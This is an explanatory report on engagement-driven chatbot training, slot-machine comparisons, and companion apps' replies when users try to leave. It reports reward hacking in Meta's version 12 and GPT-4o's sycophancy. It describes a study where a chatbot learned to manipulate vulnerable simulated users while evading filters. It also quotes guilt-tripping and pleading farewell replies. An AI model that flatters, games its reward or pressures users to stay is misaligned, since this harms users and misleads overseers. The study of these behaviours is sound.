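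Other engineers are experimenting with rewards for longer-term engagement. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated engineering post that names no company, describes reward models that predict how many more turns a conversation will have and whether the user will return the next day or week. It treats rewards for retention as experimental and warns that a model can score better in offline tests without improving engagement. The post is weak evidence about any particular product, but it shows that the idea extends beyond Chai.

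### Meta's characters

Meta lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company developed the language models behind these characters through 15 versions, starting from its Llama 3.1. They write that "our models are optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

Meta used two such metrics. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Someone active on two days out of seven scores 2/7. Engagement depth is total engagement divided by the number of people who used the characters at all, so it can fall just because a new version attracts more casual users.

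Unlike Chai in 2023, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model to give each reply a score *r* that matched their choices. It used the standard formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores one point higher, this probability is about 73 per cent. Meta then used the scores to select good replies as training examples and to guide reinforcement learning.

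Meta also used separate models of user behaviour to score replies. They predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes and whether they would give a reply a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to help rank the replies that became training examples. The chance that a conversation continues was therefore a factor in training Meta's characters, though a smaller one than in Chai's 2023 method, where it was central.

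From the launch in July 2024 to April 2025, Meta tested eight versions on the public in seven-day A/B tests. Seven increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8 per cent rise in breadth and a 19.4 per cent rise in depth. Images accounted for part of the gain. A version that let characters send them without being asked, along with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1 per cent.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but users' engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The chatbot had learned to write in ways that scored well with the reward model but that people did not care for, such as using many emojis. Engineers call this reward hacking. Meta responded by treating a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

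Nie and colleagues also explain why they did not train directly on thumbs-ups. People tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them a good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. People also give a thumbs-up to a concrete final answer more often than to the clarifying question that made it possible, which favours long answers over questions.

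Some of the changes served purposes other than longer use. The characters became better at following their creators' instructions, with violations falling from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent of replies by version 8, and they refused fewer harmless requests. The share of replies with a positive tone also rose from about 45 to 60 per cent over the 15 versions. Users may well have preferred all of these changes. But the measure of a version's success with the public was a week of engagement, which is too short to show whether someone develops a problem.

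### Indirect pressure on general assistants

Developers can train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Engagement can still influence these assistants indirectly if a company trains on users' ratings, chooses between two versions by how often people return, or depends on revenue that grows with use.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users so extravagantly that the company began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt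 that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but users seemed to like it in A/B tests, and OpenAI released it.

Meta's finding about thumbs-ups may explain how the ratings could have had this effect. Neither account shows that OpenAI set out to lengthen conversations. Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can teach it to flatter them, even if nobody measures how long they use it.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This is close to the measure that Chai calls its north star. People may return because a chatbot is useful or because using it has become a compulsive habit, and the return rate does not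 distinguish between the two.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the withdrawn GPT-4o update had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had circulated a memo that October with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Such growth targets are ordinary in the software business and do not show what any model is rewarded for in training, but they give staff a reason to prefer the version that people return to.

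Advertising adds to that incentive, because a company can show more ads to people who chat more. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised that the ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for time spent. OpenAI could still optimize for frequent visits without breaking the promise about time.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads. Its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, said in January 2026 that the company had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations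 with its AI to personalize the ads and posts they see.

These are statements of intent. Anthropic's constitution is the most specific about compulsion, but it cannot show how well the training achieved its aim. Meta's paper is more informative about training results because it reports what the company measured and which versions it released.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, shows how badly training on user feedback can go. The researchers trained a small chatbot to earn high ratings from another language model, which played the users. The situations included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some simulated users readily gave high ratings to harmful replies, such as encouragement to go back to a drug they were trying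 to quit.

The chatbot learned to give those users what they rewarded. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot turned to subtler manipulation.

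The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are in real life. It also optimized on feedback much more heavily than Meta allowed after version 12. But it does show that a chatbot can learn to exploit vulnerable people without being instructed to, if their feedback rewards exploitation, and that the average user's experience may look fine throughout.

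### What outsiders can check

Researchers can try to infer a chatbot's goals from its behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) does this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the reward that would best explain a series of choices. If a driver regularly takes the slower coast road, for example, the method might show that the driver values the view. The researchers applied it to real conversations with companion chatbots and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In comparisons they consider exploratory, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, and Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it.

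A reward inferred from a chatbot's behaviour describes that behaviour but may not match the reward its developers used, because different rewards can lead to the same replies. A chatbot may agree with a lonely user because its training rewarded long conversations, because annotators preferred warm replies, or because it imitates the sympathetic people in its training text. It is similarly hard to tell why some companion apps plead with users who say goodbye, although the pleas themselves are easy to record.

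Chai made its work easier to check than most companies did when it released its models, anonymized conversations and the labels derived from them in 2023. Other researchers can retrain the reward model and see which replies it scores highly, but they cannot rerun the A/B tests without the app and its users. Meta's paper gives percentage changes without the underlying levels, and it defines engagement depth too generally for a reader to tell whether it counts messages, minutes or something else.

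Outsiders know even less about most current products. They cannot see how much weight a company gives to user ratings or return visits in training, which versions it rejected, or whether it rejected a safer version because people used it less. They also lack records linking changes in the reward to what happened to the heaviest users over the following months. An auditor with access to the reward models and A/B test results could answer many of these questions. Without that access, training for engagement is well documented for Chai and for Meta's characters, but the evidence for the general assistants is indirect.

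## Whether chatbot rewards follow habit-forming schedules

A company can train a chatbot to lengthen conversations without knowing why people stay. Critics often compare chatbots to slot machines, which pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. If unpredictable rewards bring people back, making the rewards more regular should weaken the habit, but it would have little effect on people who come back for company or help with their work.

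### From ordinary replies to random prizes

A schedule links an action to a reward, and a chatbot app contains several such links:

| Feature | What the user does | What may follow | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | Sends a message | An answer, every time | Continuous |
| Unusually good reply | Sends a message | A delightful answer, now and then | Variable ratio |
| Regenerate button | Presses once | Another draft, better or worse | Variable ratio |
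| Unprompted message | Opens the app to check | A message, if one has arrived | Variable interval |
| Streak | Opens the app once a day | The day count rises by one | Fixed interval |
| Locked reward | Sends a set number of messages | A new picture or scene | Fixed ratio |
| Random prize | Completes a task or pays | A prize picked by chance | Variable ratio |

A chatbot answers every message within seconds, and in that respect it is more like a vending machine than a slot machine. The argument that it rewards users on a variable-ratio schedule depends instead on how good the answers are. Suppose that one reply in five, at random, delights the user. The user then needs five messages on average to get one, but sometimes needs only one message, and about one time in nine needs more than ten. A slot machine works the same way, since the chance of winning is small and stays the same on every play.

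Even a chatbot's less rewarding replies are usually worth something, while a losing spin on a slot machine costs money and returns nothing. The reward from a chatbot also varies in size, whereas Ferster and Skinner's pigeons either got grain or did not. Users can improve their chances of a good reply by writing a clearer message, but gamblers can't improve their chances on a slot machine.

Some of the variation arises because the language model gives each possible next word a probability and the app usually picks among them at random. The same message can therefore get different replies, but this does not by itself make the reward unpredictable, since two differently worded recipes for lentil soup may be equally good.

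Choosing among several drafts, as Chai does, can even make quality steadier. If the quality of drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single draft averages 0.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.29. The best of four averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Real reward models choose less accurately, but a method that Chai adopted to increase engagement can still make the quality of its chatbot's replies less variable, and so less like a slot machine's payouts.

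Predictable rewards can still build a habit. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes a health app that used virtual fish as rewards to encourage people to report data about their substance use regularly. Its designers chose a frequent, fixed schedule partly because people learn a new behaviour faster when rewards come often. A chatbot's reliable answers may similarly help new users form a habit.

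Learning theory also suggests that a habit built on reliable rewards will usually fade faster once the rewards stop than one built on unpredictable rewards. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) report in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because many apps lose most of their users.

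The regenerate button is the part of an ordinary chat that most resembles a slot machine, because each press produces a new reply without any typing. However, people usually press it because the last reply disappointed them, and they stop when they get one they like, whereas gamblers often keep playing after a win.

Chai's tests also count against the idea that the regenerate button is what keeps people coming back. Steering the chatbot away from replies that users would regenerate improved retention more than steering it towards longer conversations. If regenerating replies were the main attraction, giving people fewer reasons to do it should have made them less likely to return. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the button's effect, because the same reward model may have improved the replies in other ways.

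Unprompted messages resemble a variable-interval schedule only if people have to open the app to find out whether one has arrived. A push notification removes that uncertainty, though it can still cue a habitual response without any unpredictable reward. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a month-long study by Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), a chatbot called Day could open conversations with 22 adults and steer the discussion using strategies the participants did not know about. Participants sometimes felt pushed when it persisted with a subject, but they still controlled when a chat began and ended.

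With a streak, unlike a slot machine, the user knows exactly what will earn the next point and when. Only the first visit each day counts, as on a fixed-interval schedule with a one-day wait, so a streak gives people a reason to return every day but not to stay long. On a fixed-interval schedule, a late response still earns the reward, but a user who misses a day loses the whole streak. People probably return largely to avoid that loss.

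Rewards that unlock after a known number of messages follow a fixed-ratio schedule. Animals on this schedule tend to pause after each reward, but an app can shorten the pause by starting the next count immediately. Random prizes are the only feature in the table that can match a slot machine in nearly every respect, particularly if users pay for each draw. They are part of the game built around the chatbot, so a company could remove them without changing the chatbot's replies.

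### Shen and Yoon's account, and the AI Genie

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon made a detailed case for the comparison in a 2025 conference paper, *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*. They identify four patterns, according to extracts in *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), a page of online research notes:

- Replies vary from one attempt to the next. Shen and Yoon argue that this uncertainty tends to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, as a slot machine does.
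- Text appears at once, word by word or with a fade-in. They compare this to the graphics on a slot machine, which signal that a reward may be coming.
- Notifications and emails give the impression that the chatbot wants to talk and cares about the user.
- Replies are empathetic and agreeable, so the user feels understood. Shen and Yoon treat this as a social reward that can also activate dopamine neurons.

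The argument about dopamine draws on neuroscience from other settings, and the paper did not measure dopamine in chatbot users. Only the first pattern depends on unpredictable rewards, and the fourth works best if the chatbot is reliably kind. Word-by-word text also serves the more ordinary purpose of letting people start reading before the reply is finished. It cannot be essential to engagement, since Chai's users have long sessions with replies that appear all at once.

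In their 2026 paper on the "AI Genie", Shen, Yoon and colleagues put much more weight on users getting exactly what they want. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The name refers to the combination of a practically limitless supply of topics and characters, replies that users can tailor to their wishes, and the ease of typing a request. One user could not stop thinking about how to continue countless unfinished stories.

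The paper attributes the pull of chatbots to two kinds of reinforcement. In positive reinforcement, an action brings something pleasant, such as a scene with an admired character. In negative reinforcement, it removes something unpleasant, such as stress or loneliness. Neither requires an unpredictable outcome. Shen and colleagues even describe the "predictable and resolute positivity" of chatbots as sustaining intimacy and encouraging compulsive use.

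The Reddit posts supported two of the four earlier patterns, agreeable replies and instant answers, though only two posts mentioned instant answers. But one user blamed the unmatched variety of new responses for destroying their attention span, which is closer to the slot-machine account. The posts are better evidence of what users believe attracts them than of what actually does, and they cannot rule out a habit-forming schedule because people may not notice one that affects them.

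Other researchers also disagree over whether chatbots are predictable. In *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* (2026), Hu, Zhou and colleagues compare chatbots' "often unpredictable" replies to variable-ratio reinforcement, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute emotional dependence to the "immediacy and predictability" of AI feedback. They tested neither idea. A review by the psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), contrasts the unpredictable feedback of social media with the guaranteed, immediate responses of chatbots. Consistent replies offer a sense of safety to users prone to anxiety, according to research covered in PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*.

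A chatbot's rewards can be both predictable and unpredictable, since a user may be sure of a kind answer without knowing what it will contain. But if researchers attribute habitual use to predictability in some cases and unpredictability in others, their theory can explain any result. To test it, they have to specify which reward varies and how.

### What likes and gambling show

The best evidence that people respond to digital rewards as learning theory predicts comes from social media. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They tested whether the time between a person's posts depended on the likes that earlier posts had received.

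The model assumes that people weigh the effort of posting again quickly against the likes they miss by waiting. In a simple version of the idea, the penalty for effort is *C*/*τ* and the penalty for waiting is *Rτ*, where *τ* is the time between posts, *C* is the person's sensitivity to effort and *R* is the average rate of reward. The total is lowest when *τ* = √(*C*/*R*), so if the rate of reward quadruples, the best waiting time halves.

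The data fitted the general prediction. Instagram users waited about 18 per cent less time, a reduction of roughly eight hours, when their estimated rate of reward was high rather than low. On the forums the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. The learning model described about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect.

These patterns could have other causes. For example, someone on holiday might post more often and also have better pictures. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social network. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

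The experiment shows that likes can change behaviour, but it does not test the slot-machine idea, because the number of likes varied equally in both halves and only the average changed. The model also makes the same prediction for ratio and interval schedules, so its success cannot show which one social media follows. Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive. Applied to chatbots, the finding suggests that people will write sooner and more often if the replies are better, as one would also expect with a useful product.

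Research connected with gambling deals more directly with uncertainty. In a 2003 experiment by Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz, monkeys saw pictures that predicted fruit juice with different probabilities. Many of their dopamine neurons became gradually more active while the monkeys waited, most of all when the chance of juice was 50 per cent. The result supports the biological part of Shen and Yoon's argument. But the monkeys did not have to do anything to get the juice, and the experiment measured brain activity, not habits.

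In 2012, Rachel Horsley and colleagues tested how long frequent and infrequent gamblers kept responding on a computer task after the rewards stopped. When the rewards had been intermittent, the frequent gamblers kept responding for longer than the infrequent gamblers. Gambling may have made them more persistent, or persistent people may be more likely to become frequent gamblers. In either case, intermittent rewards may affect some people much more than others, and an experiment on average users could miss this.

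Uncertainty may explain part of gambling's appeal, but chatbots lack other features that may contribute to it. A slot machine settles each bet within seconds, and a losing player may keep playing to try to win the money back. A chatbot user has to read and write between rewards and usually has no losses to recover.

### Attachment, relief and usefulness

De Freitas and colleagues write that companion apps "may not rely on traditional mechanisms of addiction, such as dopamine-driven rewards". They found that emotional appeals to users who were saying goodbye prolonged conversations through anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. Curiosity does involve an uncertain reward, because the user stays to find out what the chatbot was about to say. Anger does not fit the comparison with slot machines, and neither does guilt, which some of the appeals try to provoke.

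People may also return to a chatbot because they are attached to it. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. A person who feels responsible for a companion chatbot may visit it for the same reason they visit a friend, even if they know what it will say.

The strongest evidence for attachment comes from a randomized trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging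 than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Even so, the people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it, and in addiction people can want something without liking it. In the trial, 23 per cent of participants showed signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

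The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth but not the predictability of its rewards, and they decided when participants used it. The trial therefore shows that wanting can grow without any deliberate change in the reward schedule. It does not show that warmth makes people return by choice, because it measured sadness and intentions rather than voluntary use afterwards.

Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did measure voluntary use. It assigned participants to either talk to a chatbot or play word games every day. In each group, 65 people answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen people in the chatbot group had used the chatbot again after the study, while 40 in the other group had gone back to the word games. Six people were still using the chatbot at the time of the survey. Talking to a companion chatbot daily evidently does not become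 a habit for most people. But the participants had not chosen the chatbot, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

Relief from loneliness could also bring people back, especially if it is short-lived, because a person who feels better during a chat but lonely again an hour later has a reason to return. A trial with 296 first-semester university students gives this idea some support. Two weeks of daily contact with a chatbot did not bring the same benefits as contact with a human peer, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, although earlier studies had found that brief chats helped in the moment.

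Many people may use chatbots often simply because they are useful. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review, cites research in which the belief that chatbots improve productivity had a stronger effect on dependence than emotional needs did. A student who opens ChatGPT twenty times before an exam may be no more compulsive than one who opens a dictionary as often.

Studies that only follow people over time have trouble separating these explanations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which had 439 people at follow-up, found that those who used chatbots for companionship at the start were more likely to do so later. The paper calls this a reinforcing dynamic, but people who were lonely at both times would show the same pattern without any reinforcement.

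The explanations differ in what they predict. If people return for relief, their use should fall when they have company. If they return because a chatbot is useful, it should fall when the work is done. If they return because they are attached to the chatbot, they should resist moving to an equally good one with a different character. The slot-machine account predicts that people would use a chatbot less if its replies became more consistent but stayed equally good on average.

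### An experiment on unpredictable replies

No published experiment appears to have tested that last prediction by varying how unpredictable a chatbot's rewards are while holding their average value constant. A company could do so with the tools Chai already uses. The app would generate several drafts of each reply and score them out of ten with a model trained on users' ratings. It would then assign new adult users at random to one of three groups:

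- In the steady group, every reply scores about 6.
- In the patterned group, every fourth reply scores 9 and the others score 5.
- In the unpredictable group, each reply has a one-in-four chance of scoring 9 and otherwise scores 5.

The average reply score is 6 in all three groups. Comparing the steady group with the patterned one would show whether uneven quality matters. The patterned and unpredictable groups get the same mix of good and mediocre replies, so any difference between them would come from unpredictability. The researchers would first have to check that users agree with the model's scores, because a reply the model rates 9 is not a reward if the user finds it dull.

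The experiment should run for at least a month. Researchers should record how often people return without a notification, how long they stay and whether they use other chatbots. They should also ask participants whether they stayed longer than they intended or tried to cut down and failed. In a final week, everyone would get replies that score 5. If the slot-machine account is right, the unpredictable group should return more often during the month and keep trying for longer in the final week.

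Groups of 10,000, the size Chai used in 2023, would be large enough to detect a rise in thirty-day retention from 10 to 12 per cent. Effects on the small share of users who struggle to stop would be harder to detect, so the researchers should plan a separate analysis of the heaviest users. It would be wrong to give someone in distress a deliberately mediocre answer, which is a reason to limit the experiment to light fiction and role-play.

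A simpler test could use the regenerate button. One group would get one new draft per press, as now, and another would get four drafts side by side after a single press. Both groups could choose among similar drafts, but only the first would have to keep pressing to see the next one. If the first group spent more time in the app and reported more unintended use, that would be evidence that revealing drafts one at a time encourages people to keep using the app.

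## How companion apps respond when users try to leave

A goodbye is better evidence than a long session that a user wants to stop, because the user has just announced an intention to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas and colleagues first recorded how six apps replied to a goodbye, then tested the same kinds of reply in experiments.

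According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11 and 20 per cent of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, but the share exceeds half on some apps after longer conversations. De Freitas calls a goodbye "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". This signal gives companies that earn money from engagement an incentive to delay the user.

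### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, an app for mental health and wellbeing. They held 200 short conversations on each. After the chatbot had answered four messages, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two people independently classified the replies, and the analysis used only those on which they agreed. They found six tactics:

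| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | An offer to show a selfie taken that day | 16% |
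| Holding the user back | A character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.AI in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent. Flourish used none. The paper's headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

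These replies came after only four exchanges, on new accounts or in fresh conversations, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random from the screen. Some people choose a jealous or possessive character because they enjoy that kind of story, and for them a character grabbing at their arm may be part of the fiction. The audit counted such replies as manipulative whether or not a user might enjoy them.

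The audit also doesn't establish why the chatbots reply this way. Training for longer conversations is an obvious possible explanation, but Chai, where such training is best documented, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested Chai through a programming interface, and its app may behave differently. Developers' written instructions or imitation of human writing could also produce pleas to stay. De Freitas and colleagues list the origin of the tactics as a question for future research. Flourish shows that a chatbot can let users leave without using these tactics, though it differs from the other apps in more than its commercial aims.

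### What the replies did to users

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, assigned at random. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. After the reply, participants could end the conversation by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

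The table shows the average results. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which different people rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
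| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which added about 3.4 messages and 80 seconds. That is more than 14 times the average number of messages after an ordinary farewell, which is why the paper's headline reports an increase of up to 14-fold. The ratio is so large mainly because people hardly ever replied to an ordinary farewell.

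Part of that gain may have little to do with manipulation. Jessie did not say what the "one more thing" was, so users had to reply to find out, whereas the ordinary farewell wished them a peaceful day and gave them nothing to answer. Because no group received a plain, friendly question, the experiment cannot separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of any message that invites a response.

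To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they felt right after Jessie's reply. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a tactic changes a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stay longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect on how many messages and words people sent and how long they stayed. Anger was associated with more messages and words for every tactic, but not with more time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

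A second experiment, with 1,160 US adults, supports the finding on curiosity. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The effect on engagement was the same whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. The role of anger is less certain, because the researchers could not randomly assign feelings, and participants rated theirs only after the conversation ended.

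The conversations suggest that politeness also kept people writing. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated their wish to leave in 75 per cent of them and answered politely in 43 per cent. One person reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of people trying to say goodbye again without being rude. The questionnaire did not ask about politeness, so the mediation analysis could not measure its role.

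These results are good evidence that such replies delay people when they try to leave, but much weaker evidence about compulsive use. Participants said goodbye when instructed to, not when they had decided to stop, and the study did not measure whether they came back the next day. If a user received the hint every day and always reacted as the participants did, it would add roughly ten minutes a week. The effect could be larger for someone who is attached to a companion and feels guilty about leaving it, or smaller for someone who has seen the same trick many times.

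### The price for the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a fictional app called Companiona. The exchange ended with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics. Holding the user back raised the intention to quit by 28 points, and claiming to be hurt raised it by 24. Both tactics also made people more inclined to criticize the app to others and to think its maker deserved a lawsuit. The experiment did not measure trust directly. The closest measure was how manipulative the reply seemed, and participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

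The hint about "one more thing" did not raise the intention to quit. A company that compared replies in A/B tests would therefore have a commercial reason to drop the needy and coercive replies and keep the hint, which held people longest. In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" such manipulation. The ratings support a weaker claim. People found the hint more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app.

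According to a summary of the research for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, curiosity prolongs the conversation less when people sense an intent to manipulate them. Users who know about the tactic may therefore resist it better. The figures on quitting are weaker evidence than those on further messages, because people can more easily say they would leave an imaginary app than leave a companion they have talked to for a year.

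### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is only one way an app can keep a user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the whole experience of a new customer. From a list of more than 130 apps, the researchers chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship with a customizable character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Only Replika was also in the farewell audit.

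Following a script on a factory-reset phone, one researcher created an account and a character, explored the free features, bought a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message. After the sign-up stage, two team members independently reviewed each app's recordings and marked designs that served the company at the user's expense and features that made the character seem human.

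Characters in all five apps claimed a connection with the user very early. They often expressed openness, vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation, when they had only a few messages and the user's settings to base this on.

All five apps also encouraged regular visits. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave a daily reward in virtual currency. Others showed messages expressing worry after the user had been away, or sent unprompted notifications. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought between visits. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Some of Linky's messages seemed to come from other people, and the app did not make clear which ones came from AI characters.

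The apps also used the relationship to sell subscriptions. Replika showed the user's companion behind its subscription screen, and the companion reacted happily when the user bought something for it. Paradot notified users that the character was forming memories, but showed them an upgrade offer when they tapped to see those memories.

Near the end, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's also asked for a reason. HiWaifu sent a slightly reproachful message in which the character walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, so they show what a customer may encounter but not how often.

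The audit helps in judging intent because it separates the screens a company designed from the text a language model generated. Of the 171 humanlike features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in the model's output and 20 could have come from either. A plea in a chat might be an accident of training, but somebody at the company chose to put the companion on Replika's subscription screen.

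The counts depend on judgement, however. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a practice, such as rewarding users for inviting friends, was ordinary marketing or manipulation. The audit covered a new user's experience in November 2025 and did not measure how users reacted. The team also searched nearly 14,000 reviews on Google's app store, where users praised humanlike features more often than they complained about them. One user liked having "an AI companion who feels like a real person", so the feature that makes leaving harder may also be the reason that person installed the app.

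### General assistants

Tests of general assistants cover more than how a chatbot responds to a goodbye. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine rules for a chatbot's social behavior, written with advice from psychologists and industry safety staff. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", meaning tactics the user didn't ask for that keep a chat going, draw the user back later or make the user emotionally dependent. Others forbid flattery, invented personal experiences and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

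The team collected 969 opening messages. About a third came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and other language models rewrote the rest from similar conversations. Each message came with a list of the rules that an older chatbot had broken when answering it. The researchers then had 26 models answer the messages, and another model judged whether their answers broke the same rules.

The best results came from models released in September 2026. Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8 per cent of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6 per cent. The openly downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60 per cent. Rates in everyday use should be lower, because the test uses messages that had already caused a chatbot to fail. The figures also combine all nine rules, so they do not measure how often each model tries to prolong a conversation. Across the 26 models,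 the three rules most often broken concerned failing to disclose being an AI, replacing human relationships and flattery, rather than engagement hooks.

Replies were worse later in a conversation. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable but a later one had not. Grok 4.7 broke at least one rule in 39 per cent of these conversations, compared with 32 per cent of the opening messages. Part of the difference arises because a model has more chances to break a rule in a longer conversation.

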